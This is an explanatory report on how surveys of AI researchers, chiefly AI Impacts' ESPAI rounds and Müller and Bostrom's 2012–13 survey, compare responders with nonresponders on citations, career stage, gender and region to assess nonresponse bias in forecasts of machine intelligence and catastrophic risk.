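# Responders and nonresponders in surveys of AI researchers: what comparisons of citations, seniority and affiliation show

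## How responders are compared with people who did not answer

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers ask how fast the technology will advance and how it will affect society. Their best-known questions are when machines will match human workers and how likely advanced AI is to end in catastrophe. Most invited researchers do not answer, and those who do may think differently from those who do not. To find out how much the two groups differ, several survey teams have compared them on public facts such as citations, employer and the year they began a doctorate.

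### Who receives an invitation and who answers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed published researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). For the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues emailed people who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues widened the list to five conferences and a journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Most machine learning research is published at conferences, so a list of conference authors can roughly represent the field.

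Participants mostly give probabilities. Many questions are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined in the survey as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In one question, participants give the year by which they think HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible. In another, they divide their probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

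A responder is an invited person who answered the survey, and a nonresponder is one who did not. AI Impacts uses a low threshold, counting anyone who answered at least one question as a responder. The response rate is the number of responders divided by the number of people whose invitation reached a working address. In 2023 the team gathered about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459. From these, 2,778 people responded, a response rate of 15%. Dividing by all the names would give just under 13%.

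Response rates in the large surveys range from about 4% to the 2016 survey's 21%. The May 2024 survey behind *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) drew on authors from the same six venues as ESPAI 2023 and had a response rate of 6.2%. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) received more than 4,000 responses for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, more than any ESPAI round up to 2023, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its own methods puts their response rate at 4%. AI Impacts has an interest in the comparison with its own survey, since it uses the figure to defend that survey.

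### Silence, skipped questions and people missing from the list

Nearly all the missing opinions in ESPAI 2023 come from unit nonresponse, where a person ignores or declines the whole survey. Item nonresponse, where a participant leaves a single question blank, was small. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and about 95% of responders reached the end. Few people answered any one question because the software showed most questions only to a random subset, though critics sometimes attribute this to item nonresponse. AI Impacts estimates that around 15% of the people who looked at the survey left after the first pages without answering anything, and they count as nonresponders.

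A researcher can also be missing from a survey because no one invited her. Survey teams draw their invitations from a list called the sampling frame, such as all authors at a conference in one year. The coverage gap is the group of people who belong to the population of interest but are not on that list. It includes authors whose email addresses the team could not find and researchers at companies that publish little.

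Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, raised both problems in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She objected that the 2023 frame left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Comparing responders with nonresponders cannot address this coverage problem, because researchers who published only at those conferences are in neither group. Mitchell also ignored her own invitation to the survey. "I generally just don't respond to e-mails from people I don't know," she explained, and she guessed that junior people with emptier inboxes answer more often. A team can test that guess about nonresponse by comparing the seniority of responders and nonresponders.

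### How silence turns into error

Nonresponse bias is the difference between the responders' answer and the answer that all invited people would have given. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, reduce it to a product:

bias = (share of invited people who did not respond) × (responders' average − nonresponders' average)

If a share R of the people invited respond, the average over everyone invited is R times the responders' average plus (1 − R) times the nonresponders' average. Subtracting this from the responders' average gives the formula, (1 − R) times the difference between the two groups' averages.

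The error from nonresponse depends on both the share of people who don't respond and how much they differ from those who do. Groves and Couper show this with an invented survey of spending on clothes in which responders report $201 a quarter. If 5% of people don't respond and they spend $501, the survey's estimate is $15 too low. If 40% don't respond but they spend $228, the estimate is only $10.80 too low, despite the much higher nonresponse. If 40% don't respond and they spend $501, it is $120 too low.

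The same arithmetic applies to AI risk. In the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%, between 38% and 51% of responders, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. If, hypothetically, only 28% of nonresponders would have said the same, the 38% figure would be too high by 0.85 × (38 − 28) = 8.5 percentage points, and the true figure would be 29.5%. Without some information about nonresponders, the 38% result shows only that the true figure is between 5.7%, if none of them held that view, and 90.7%, if all of them did.

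A survey team knows its nonresponse rate but not how the people who didn't respond would have answered. This problem is central to *The Hidden 25 Percent*, an analysis of nonresponse in the 1980 General Social Survey in the United States. The rate is not a substitute for the missing answers. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 specialised studies in which nonresponse rates and measured bias had very little correlation. A 15% response rate allows a large bias but does not by itself make one likely. It would still call for an investigation under *Nonresponse Bias Analysis*, a standard of NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, which requires one whenever response falls below 85%.

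The most direct method is to persuade a random sample of nonresponders to answer. If they differ greatly from responders, the sample can be small. In the clothing example where the 40% who did not answer spend $501, Groves and Couper calculate that seven nonresponders would be enough to detect the bias, compared with more than 20,000 in the mildest case. But researchers who have ignored several emails tend to ignore the next one. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, pressed 28 nonresponders and got three answers. Most teams have therefore used facts they can collect without anyone's cooperation.

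### Looking up the people who stayed silent

Survey teams compare responders with nonresponders on traits they can find without the invited person's help, usually citations, career stage, employer, country and gender. They check whether each trait is balanced, meaning that its distribution is similar in the two groups.

The team begins by drawing a random sample of nonresponders, since looking up many thousands of people would take too long. This requires a record of which addresses produced an answer, which personal survey links can provide. The sample should exclude people whose invitations bounced, because they never had the chance to refuse and may differ from people who did, for instance by having changed jobs. Sample size also limits the comparison. With the 369 responders and 589 nonresponders in the 2023 check, chance alone can produce a gap of six or seven percentage points in a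 trait that half of all researchers share.

The next step is to look each person up online. In the 2016 check, the team used academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar, whose profiles list a researcher's papers and citations. The profiles often also give the h-index, the largest number h such that the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. If a name is common, a profile may belong to someone else or mix the papers of several people. The timing of the search also matters. The 2016 survey closed in June, and the team collected citation counts the following February. This delay is harmless if both groups' counts are collected on the same date, but collecting responders' counts one year and nonresponders' the next would make the nonresponders look more eminent than they are.

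Researchers then have to sort people into categories using information from web pages, which involves guessing. They may infer gender from a name or a photograph. Grace and colleagues used the region of a person's undergraduate university as a proxy for country of origin, knowing that many Asian researchers now work elsewhere. Employer categories can also overlap. In 2016, 82% of responders worked in academia and 21% in industry, so some must have counted as both. Random coding errors tend to make responders and nonresponders look more alike than they are. If a coder mislabels one person in ten in both groups, a true gap of 20 percentage points between the shares working in industry shrinks to 16.

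Errors that differ between the groups are worse. If a team takes responders' traits from the questionnaire but looks up nonresponders' traits, a gap between the groups may reflect only the difference in method. For example, a person with a university post and a company job might tick "industry", while a coder who finds the university page first writes "academia". The National Research Council relays a similar warning that differences between survey participants and outside records can come from how each source measures a trait. In both 2016 and 2023, AI Impacts used the better design and looked up both responders and nonresponders in public sources.

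Some people have no profile. For the 2016 survey, the team put people with no recorded gender or region in a separate category and left people with missing citations or career dates out of the averages. A separate category shows how much data is missing, whereas leaving people out can make responders and nonresponders look alike when they differ. Suppose that researchers with a profile average 1,000 citations and those without one average 100. If 10% of responders and 20% of nonresponders lack a profile, the true averages are 910 and 820, but both groups average 1,000 in the comparison.

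Finally, the team compares the two groups. A single researcher with 100,000 citations raises the average of a group of 400 by 250. Taking logarithms of citation counts, as the 2016 team did alongside the raw averages, reduces the effect of such outliers. Teams often report a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large if the groups did not really differ. The p-value depends heavily on sample size, unlike the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the trait's standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread. If responders began their doctorates eight years ago on average and nonresponders ten, and the standard deviation is ten years, the standardised difference is 0.2. With 400 people in each group, such a gap gives a p-value of about 0.005, and with 50 in each, about 0.32. The same imbalance can therefore be statistically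 significant in a large study but not in a small one.

### When an imbalance matters

A difference in some trait between responders and nonresponders does not by itself distort a survey's result. Survey teams often correct for nonresponse by weighting, which counts each responder more heavily if few people of the same type answered. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, show that weighting on a trait reduces bias substantially only if the trait is related both to whether people respond and to what they answer. The same condition determines which looked-up traits deserve concern. In an invented example, half of the invited researchers work at universities and half at companies, and the survey asks whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

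| | Response rate (university / company) | Share saying yes (university / company) | True share | Share among responders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only responding differs | 20% / 10% | 30% / 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Only opinion differs | 15% / 15% | 40% / 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Both differ | 20% / 10% | 40% / 20% | 30% | 33.3% |

Bias appears only in the last row, where counting every company responder twice brings the figure back to 30%. The bias is fairly small, about three points, even though university researchers were twice as likely to respond and twice as likely to say yes. Undergraduate study in Asia is a real example of a trait linked to both response and opinion. AI Impacts reported that people who had studied there responded less often in 2023, and that those who did respond expected HLMI sooner.

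The condition also applies to things that no web page records, such as an opinion about AI risk that affects whether a person opens or deletes the invitation. Surveys of volunteering in the United States have had a similar problem, because people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys. The National Research Council reports that this difference persists within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments for characteristics such as age and sex cannot remove the bias.

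## Two small expert surveys: Müller and Bostrom, and a Delphi panel on AI forecasting

A survey team can find out whether someone's opinions led them to delete an invitation only by getting an answer from that person later. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at the University of Oxford, tried to do this for their 2012–13 survey, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The survey asked when HLMI would arrive and how good or bad it would be for humanity. Its definition of HLMI sets a lower bar than ESPAI's, because the machine only has to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

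### Four groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups. The PT-AI group had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, organised by Müller. The AGI group had attended two Oxford conferences in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, human-like abilities. EETN is the Greek association for AI, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 was a list of the hundred most cited living authors in AI.

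| Group | Invited | Responded | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| EETN | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

These response rates count everyone on each list in the denominator, including people whose invitations weren't delivered. People who belonged to more than one group received one invitation, but their answers counted in each group, so the total of 170 can include the same person twice.

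The first two groups knew who was writing to them, while most people in the other two probably did not, and Müller and Bostrom think this affected the response rates. The AGI group, which was also the most committed to the idea of general AI, responded most often, so it makes up 42% of the responses but only 20% of the invitations. It also expected HLMI earliest and gave the highest probability of catastrophe. Weighting each group by the number of people invited lowers the average probability of an extremely bad outcome from 17% to about 12% (the 17% comes from the rounded group figures; the paper's own total is 18%). The adjusted figure is shaky, since 26 Greek researchers carry almost half the weight.

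### Pressing nonresponders for an answer

Weighting the groups cannot correct for differences between responders and nonresponders within a group. Müller and Bostrom worried that people who considered HLMI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore the survey. Their letter asked people to answer "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, still refused, writing "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire" and calling it a waste of time.

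Some sceptics did answer. About 18% of responders ticked the statement that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, and 28 of the 170 said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 90%. But the published averages leave out every answer of "never", so that answer from Dreyfus would not have changed them. If the 28 answers counted as later than any date, the median for a 90% chance would be roughly the 85th earliest of the 142 dated answers. The published median, 2075, is roughly the 71st.

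To find out what nonresponders thought, Müller and Bostrom randomly chose 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100. They left out the AGI group because it already seemed biased in the opposite direction. They could not include EETN because they had invited its members through a mailing list and did not know who had answered. They wrote personally to each of the 28 people chosen, who had already ignored an invitation and two reminders, and explained that a reply would help the survey team understand bias. One person from PT-AI and two from TOP100 answered.

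The table compares the dates in these new replies with those of the original responders in the same group.

| Replies | Compared with the group's | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (one) | mean | 12 years earlier | 9 years earlier | 2 years earlier |
| PT-AI (one) | median | 8 years later | 55 years later | 169 years later |
| TOP100 (two) | mean | 19 years earlier | 47 years earlier | 138 years earlier |
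| TOP100 (two) | median | 9 years earlier | 25 years earlier | 40 years earlier |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that the sample was too small for a confident judgment, but that they had found no support for the worry that nonresponders expect HLMI later. The two TOP100 replies fit this conclusion better than the PT-AI reply does. Adding the differences back to the group figures shows that the two highly cited researchers gave, on average, 2025 for a 50% chance and 2030 for a 90% chance. The PT-AI participant's date for a 50% chance works out as 2083 from the mean and 2103 from the median. These should be the same, so the published numbers must contain a mistake. Either date is decades later than 2048, the median for those in that group who had answered the first time. The participant was earlier than the group's mean only because a few extremely late dates, on a form that accepted any year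 up to 5000, had pulled the mean up to 2092.

### Why three replies settle little

This kind of check is rare because it compares opinions rather than traits that can be looked up. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, trace the method to a 1946 paper by Hansen and Hurwitz. The method uses a follow-up sample of nonresponders to represent all of them, and it assumes that everyone in the sample answers. Neusy and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic today.

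In Müller and Bostrom's survey of AI experts, 25 of the 28 nonresponders who were contacted again still did not reply. If the two who replied from the TOP100 group represented all 71 of its nonresponders, the group's mean date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would move from 2072 to about 2039, but those two people would account for 71% of the weight in the new mean.

The two early dates could also easily be a coincidence. The form started at 2012, so if the two dates averaged 2025, neither can have been later than 2038. If 60% of the nonresponders in TOP100 expected HLMI after 2050, two nonresponders picked at random would still both give earlier dates 16% of the time. These two were not picked at random, since they were the ones who replied after a personal email. Someone who objects to the questionnaire itself, as Dreyfus did, seems less likely to reply than someone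 who was just busy.

A follow-up survey of nonresponders can work if nearly everyone answers. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, describes a postal survey of nurses with response rates of 27% in California and 39% in Pennsylvania. His team sampled 1,300 nonresponders and offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and 91% answered. In California, 10.6% of these nurses were men, compared with 6.0% of the original responders, and 15.8% were of Filipino origin, compared with 10.0%. But both groups gave their hospitals the same average rating on a four-point scale, 2.18 in California and 2.33 in Pennsylvania. Comparing only demographic traits would have wrongly suggested that the hospital ratings were biased. Some other answers differed slightly, such as how burned out the Pennsylvania nurses felt. Müller and Bostrom had less room to shorten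 their questionnaire, which had only seven questions.

Their follow-up comparison also covers only the dates, although the survey's answers about risk have been at least as influential. In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that more than half of the 29 TOP100 responders, so at least 15 people, gave at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. If it was exactly 15, the share among all hundred researchers could be anywhere from 15% to 86%. Dafoe and Russell also quote Bostrom's view that the survey's median dates put too little probability on late arrival.

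### A Delphi panel of 32 invited experts

In a Delphi study, researchers question a panel of experts in several rounds and show them the group's answers between rounds. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used one to decide which questions and methods researchers should prioritise when forecasting AI. They did not ask when HLMI would arrive. They identified only 32 suitable experts, most with experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and invited them all. Six answered the first email and nine more after a reminder, a response rate of 47%. Twelve of these 15 completed the second round, in which they rated the questions and methods, so the final ratings come from 38% of the people invited.

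The team looked up both groups' citations on Google Scholar on the same day in February 2020. Their comparison covers the first round.

| | Responders (15) | Nonresponders (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 5 | 7 |
| Industry | 4 | 4 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 6 |
| Government | 2 | 0 |
| Had published on the topic | 10 | 17 |
| Citations: mean / median | 5,978 / 1,195 (published only) | 7,455 / 2,088 |
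| h-index: mean / median | 22.3 / 11 (published only) | 21.1 / 12 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much in groups of this size. Academics make up 33% of responders and 41% of nonresponders, but even a gap of 17 points or more would arise by chance nearly half the time. Both government experts answered, which would happen about one time in five if the 15 responders were drawn at random from the 32.

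The difference in publications is less likely to be due to chance. All 17 nonresponders had published on the topic, while five of the 15 responders had not. If the responders were a random draw from the 32 experts, all five unpublished experts would be among them only 1.5% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because this gap was singled out after looking at several. The five had all helped develop forecasting platforms, such as prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues took the gap as some evidence that practitioners were overrepresented compared with researchers.

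The citation averages for responders also exclude these five people. If they had no citations, the responders' mean would fall from 5,978 to 3,985, and the gap between the two groups' means would grow from about 1,480 to 3,470. This is the extreme case, since the five may have published on other topics.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues nevertheless considered the responders generally representative of the people they had invited. They suggested that inviting almost everyone in a small field meant inviting its most successful researchers, who may be less likely to take part. They also judged from the nonresponders' published work that including these researchers would not have changed the broad results. Published work is more direct evidence of a researcher's opinions than a citation count is, but the paper gives no details of how they made this judgment.

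In the first round, about 60% of the panel's suggestions on methods concerned statistical modelling and about 25% concerned human judgment. People who build prediction markets might be expected to favour methods that rely on human judgment. If such practitioners were overrepresented on the panel and did lean that way, the full group of 32 would have favoured statistics even more strongly.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues have facts about all 17 of their nonresponders but no answers from them, while Müller and Bostrom got answers from only three of the 28 nonresponders they approached. Müller and Bostrom knew which of the hundred most cited authors had answered, so they could also have compared the citations of the 29 responders with those of the other 71, but their paper does not.

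### Why citation counts need medians or logarithms

In the Delphi study, the nonresponders' mean of 7,455 citations is more than three times their median of 2,088 because a few researchers hold most of the citations. The 17 nonresponders have about 126,700 citations in total. Nine of them have at most 2,088 each, or 18,800 together, so the other eight hold at least 85% of the total. Among the ten responders who had published, the five most cited hold at least 90%.

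The mean citation count mostly reflects the most-cited people. If one nonresponder had more than about 31,100 citations, leaving that person out would bring the nonresponders' mean below the responders' 5,978 but hardly change the median. The responders' mean is 20% lower than the nonresponders', while their median is 43% lower.

The h-index is less skewed than total citations, because a single paper can raise it by only one, even if that paper has 10,000 citations. The nonresponders' mean h-index is 1.8 times their median, compared with 3.6 times for citations. The two groups look much more alike on the h-index, with the responders having a slightly higher mean and the nonresponders a slightly higher median.

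Averaging logarithms keeps everyone in the calculation but measures differences as ratios, so going from 100 citations to 1,000 counts the same as going from 10,000 to 100,000. For example, four researchers with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 citations have a mean of 27,775. The base-10 logarithms of their counts are 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3.5, or about 3,160 citations when converted back. If the most cited researcher's count doubled, the ordinary mean would rise to 52,775, while the figure from the logarithms would rise only to about 3,760.

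Zero has no logarithm, so a team that takes logarithms of citation counts must either drop people without citations, which can hide a difference like the one among the Delphi responders, or first add one to every count. A median is unstable in a very small group because it depends on the one or two people in the middle. The 2016 AI Impacts survey compared groups of about 400 people each, so this problem affects it much less.

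## The 2016 AI Impacts survey: 406 responders against 399 nonresponders

A comparison of 15 people with 17 can reveal only very large differences. For the 2016 ESPAI, the survey team compared about 400 responders with about 400 nonresponders, enough to detect much smaller differences. Grace and colleagues published the results in a supplement to their 2017 paper and repeated them in the peer-reviewed version a year later.

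### The invitation and the questionnaire

The team contacted 1,634 authors, and by the paper's count 352 of them (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

Grace and colleagues worried that researchers with strong views would be more likely to take part, so they kept the survey to about 12 minutes, promised confidentiality and offered a financial reward for finishing. Their email did not mention the survey's content or goals. People learned the subject only after clicking through to a welcome screen, which AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* reproduces under the title "2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI".

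A vague email makes people's opinions about AI less likely to determine whether they open the survey. People can still leave once they see the title, and the vague wording has no effect on other reasons for not responding, such as a full inbox.

### The comparison in full

The team randomly sampled 399 of the authors who had not responded, just under a third of them. Connor Flexman then looked up the responders and the sampled nonresponders. The supplement has twelve comparisons of the two groups.

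| Trait | Responders (406) | Nonresponders (399) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate study in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% | 0.283 |
| Undergraduate study in Europe | 27.1% | 23.6% | 0.284 |
| Undergraduate study in the Middle East | 7.1% | 6.3% | 0.721 |
| Undergraduate study in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% | 0.307 |
| Undergraduate study elsewhere | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.000 |
| Region unknown | 8.4% | 12.5% | 0.070 |
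| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% | 0.020 |
| Men | 91.9% | 84.2% | 0.001 |
| Gender unknown | 2.7% | 5.8% | 0.048 |
| Citations (mean) | 2,740.5 | 4,528.0 | 0.011 |
| Logarithm of citations (mean) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 0.0015 |
| Years since starting a doctorate (mean) | 8.6 | 11.1 | 0.00006 |

For the last three rows, the team used t-tests, which compare the gap between two averages with the gaps that chance would typically produce. For the other rows, it used the equivalent test for proportions.

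Responders were on average two and a half years earlier in their careers than nonresponders, which fits Margaret Mitchell's guess that junior people answer more often. They also had 39% fewer citations. The most-cited researchers do not explain this gap, because comparing the logarithms of the citation counts gives much the same result. Converted back to citations, the typical responder had about 365 and the typical nonresponder about 600.

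Women were about half as common among responders as among nonresponders, though the counts are small (22 and 40). Given the overall response rate, this implies that roughly 13% of the invited women responded, compared with 23% of the men.

Nonresponders were also harder to trace (see the rows for unknown region and gender). The team did not report how many people it left out of the averages for lack of a citation count or career date, but there must have been some, because the paper's charts of responders who forecast HLMI cover 224 people with a citation count but only 200 with a career date. If citation counts were missing as often as regions, and everyone without a count had no citations, the averages would fall to about 2,510 for responders and 3,960 for nonresponders. Responders would still have 37% fewer citations, so missing data on that scale cannot explain the gap.

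### Small differences with small p-values

In the main text, Grace and colleagues describe the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin as small. Yet six of the twelve p-values are below 0.05, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The tests are not independent, since the three gender rows must add up to 100%, but the p-value for career length would remain significant after any reasonable correction for the number of tests.

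Both descriptions can be true in groups this large. The test statistics in the supplement imply standardised differences of about 0.18 for citations, 0.22 for their logarithm and 0.28 for years since starting a doctorate. Psychologists conventionally treat 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium, so it is fair to call these gaps small, but a reader who sees only the main text could easily conclude that the team found no imbalance.

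Because of these imbalances, the responders also differ from the full group of authors contacted. By the formula for nonresponse bias, their careers are about two years shorter on average, and their average citation count is about 1,400 lower. Women make up 5.4% of the responders and about 9% of everyone contacted.

### Why 406 and not 352

The comparison includes 54 more responders than the survey's published total. Grace and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy in either version of the paper.

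The total of 352 cannot include everyone who answered at least one question. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, counts 355 researchers who answered just one of the survey's questions, on how good or bad HLMI would be. A footnote in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) may explain the difference. It mentions an initial round in which a small number of people may have answered a slightly different version of a question, and AI Impacts left those answers out of its results. The 406 may include people from that round, or people who answered too few questions to count in the final total, but neither explanation is confirmed. The figure of 352 became standard, and when Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) invited the 2016 participants to a new survey in 2019, they contacted 352 people.

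The discrepancy matters only if the extra 54 differ from the other 352 responders. If they resembled nonresponders, including them made the two groups look more alike than they were. The gaps without them would then be about 15% wider, at 2.9 years instead of 2.5 and roughly 2,060 citations instead of 1,790.

### What 400 against 400 can detect

No difference between regions was statistically significant. How reassuring this is depends on the test's power, the probability of getting a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

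With 400 people in each group, the standardised difference between two averages has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/400), or about 0.07. At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 0.14 here. If the true difference were exactly 0.14, the observed one would fall below that threshold half the time. For the observed difference to clear it 80% of the time, the true one has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away:

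detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/400) ≈ 0.20

In this survey, 0.2 standard deviations is about 1.8 years of career or 2,000 citations. That is equivalent to a gap of ten percentage points for a trait that half of all researchers share, nine points for one that 30% share, and six points for one that 10% share.

The largest gap between named regions was for undergraduate study in Asia, at 3.8 points. If that was the true gap, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,400 people in each group, more than the team invited in total. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about three points in the opposite direction to ten points in the observed direction. The result therefore doesn't show that people who studied in Asia responded at the same rate as everyone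 else.

These calculations, like the team's tests, treat both groups as samples from a larger population. The estimates are more precise if the question is only about the people invited to the survey. The team looked up every responder, so the responders' averages have no sampling error, and it sampled nearly a third of the nonresponders. The detectable difference then falls to about 0.12 standard deviations, and the p-value for the Asian gap falls from 0.28 to about 0.05. This is weak evidence of a real difference, in the same direction as the one AI Impacts found in 2023.

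### How much bias the check rules out

Grace and colleagues wrote that "we can rule out large bias due to the demographic variables we measured" but that they "cannot rule out non-response biases due to unmeasured variables".

The claim about measured variables holds up reasonably well, even though responders and nonresponders differed on several of them. Gender is the easiest to assess. Women's share of responders is 3.6 points lower than their share of everyone contacted. Even if every woman and no man held some opinion, this gap would distort the share of researchers holding it by only 3.6 points.

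The bias from career length also depends on how strongly career length correlates with the answers. If the correlation were 0.3, which would be fairly strong for an opinion question, the responders' average answer would be off by about 0.07 standard deviations. That is roughly three percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides researchers evenly.

Region could matter more, because responders who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. But if the share who studied in Asia really was ten points higher among nonresponders, and the share who studied in North America ten points lower, correcting for this would make a simple average of the forecasts only about three and a half years earlier. The overall forecast was 45 years.

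These limits apply to each trait separately, and several small biases in the same direction could add up. Grace and colleagues tested whether the traits predicted HLMI dates, but they did not publish a similar test for the probability of an extremely bad outcome. For answers about risk, their conclusion therefore depends on the differences between the groups being small.

The comparison also covered few variables. The paper gives the shares of responders in academia and industry but not the shares of nonresponders, although a person's employer is often easier to find than the year they began a doctorate. The comparison could not show whether people at companies were less likely to respond, or whether people already interested in the future of AI were more likely to.

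In the journal version, Grace and colleagues describe their participants as "a large, representative sample of AI experts", which is a broader claim than the comparison with nonresponders can support. They acknowledge that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning rather than AI as a whole, and in response cite a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. The median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 among Walsh's AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 in the 2016 ESPAI. This agreement gives some reassurance about the coverage gap, at least for HLMI dates, but little about nonresponse, because Walsh's figures also come only from people who chose to answer. If researchers who found the question silly ignored both surveys, the medians could agree and still be too early.

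### Using the 2016 check to defend the 2022 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17% (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). Among responders, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Bloomberg, The Economist and The New York Times all cited the survey.

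Given the response rate, researchers who were more concerned about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, might have been more likely to respond. Katja Grace, who led the survey, thought that this was possible but that the effect was probably very slight, partly because she had kept the subject vague until people began the survey, and partly because responders in the 2016 check had not looked very different from a random sample of nonresponders. She had also hoped that the payment, usually $50 for about 15 minutes, would motivate people more than the wish to express a particular view, though she doubted that it had raised the response rate much. She knew of no easy way to get much more evidence.

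The vague invitation is the more relevant of these two reasons because it directly affects whether people could choose to respond based on their concern about AI. The 2016 check compared only careers and demographics, and it covered different people six years earlier.

The 2016 result carries over to 2022 only if similar kinds of people responded, and declined to respond, in both years. Some conditions hardly changed, since both surveys were short and paid and neither invitation revealed much. The fall in the response rate from 21% to 17% matters little by itself. If the difference between responders and nonresponders stayed the same, the bias would grow by only about 5%, because nonresponders would be 83% of those invited instead of 79%.

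The group of people invited had changed more by 2022. AI Impacts contacted 2.6 times as many authors that year as in 2016, even though it had randomly assigned some of the 2022 authors to another team's survey. A field growing this fast takes in many newcomers, and the 2016 data cannot show how they respond to surveys.

The survey was also better known by 2022. According to AI Impacts, the 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, so more of the people invited in 2022 could have guessed the survey's questions. AI Impacts doubts that such recognition matters much. It reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates, and that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

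The 2022 median was also 5%, but the average probability of an extremely bad outcome rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, and the share of responders who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more rose from 49% to 69%. Researchers may have become more worried, or worried researchers may have become more likely to respond. Comparing the 2016 responders and nonresponders cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it provides no information about who ignored the 2022 invitation.

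AI Impacts does not appear to have compared responders with nonresponders in its 2022 survey. Its page on the survey explains how it found email addresses and cleaned the data but describes no such comparison. Its FAQ, which calls the 2022 write-up "terse", mentions one only for 2023. In the 2025 paper that presents both surveys, Grace and colleagues write that most groups responded at similar rates, but this appears to refer to the 2023 comparison. About 3,500 of the people contacted in 2022 did not respond, and looking up a random 400 of them would have taken about as much work as the 2016 check.

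## The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues: lower h-indexes and more academics among responders

Between the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys, a separate team surveyed the same kind of researchers and compared responders with nonresponders. Two of its members, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, had also worked on the 2016 survey. This time the team also compared employers, and used a regression to separate traits that tend to occur together.

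### One survey, three papers, two response rates

In September and October 2019 the team emailed 2,652 people, all the authors at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences. It also wrote to the people who had answered the 2016 survey. The questionnaire took a median of 17 minutes, and one responder in ten received a $250 gift card by lottery. The team counted the 524 people who completed at least some part of the survey as responders.

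The answers appeared in three papers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) covers trust in institutions, AI safety and military work. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot and colleagues, 2021) covers where researchers might move and why. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the HLMI forecasts and has the same main title as the Delphi study.

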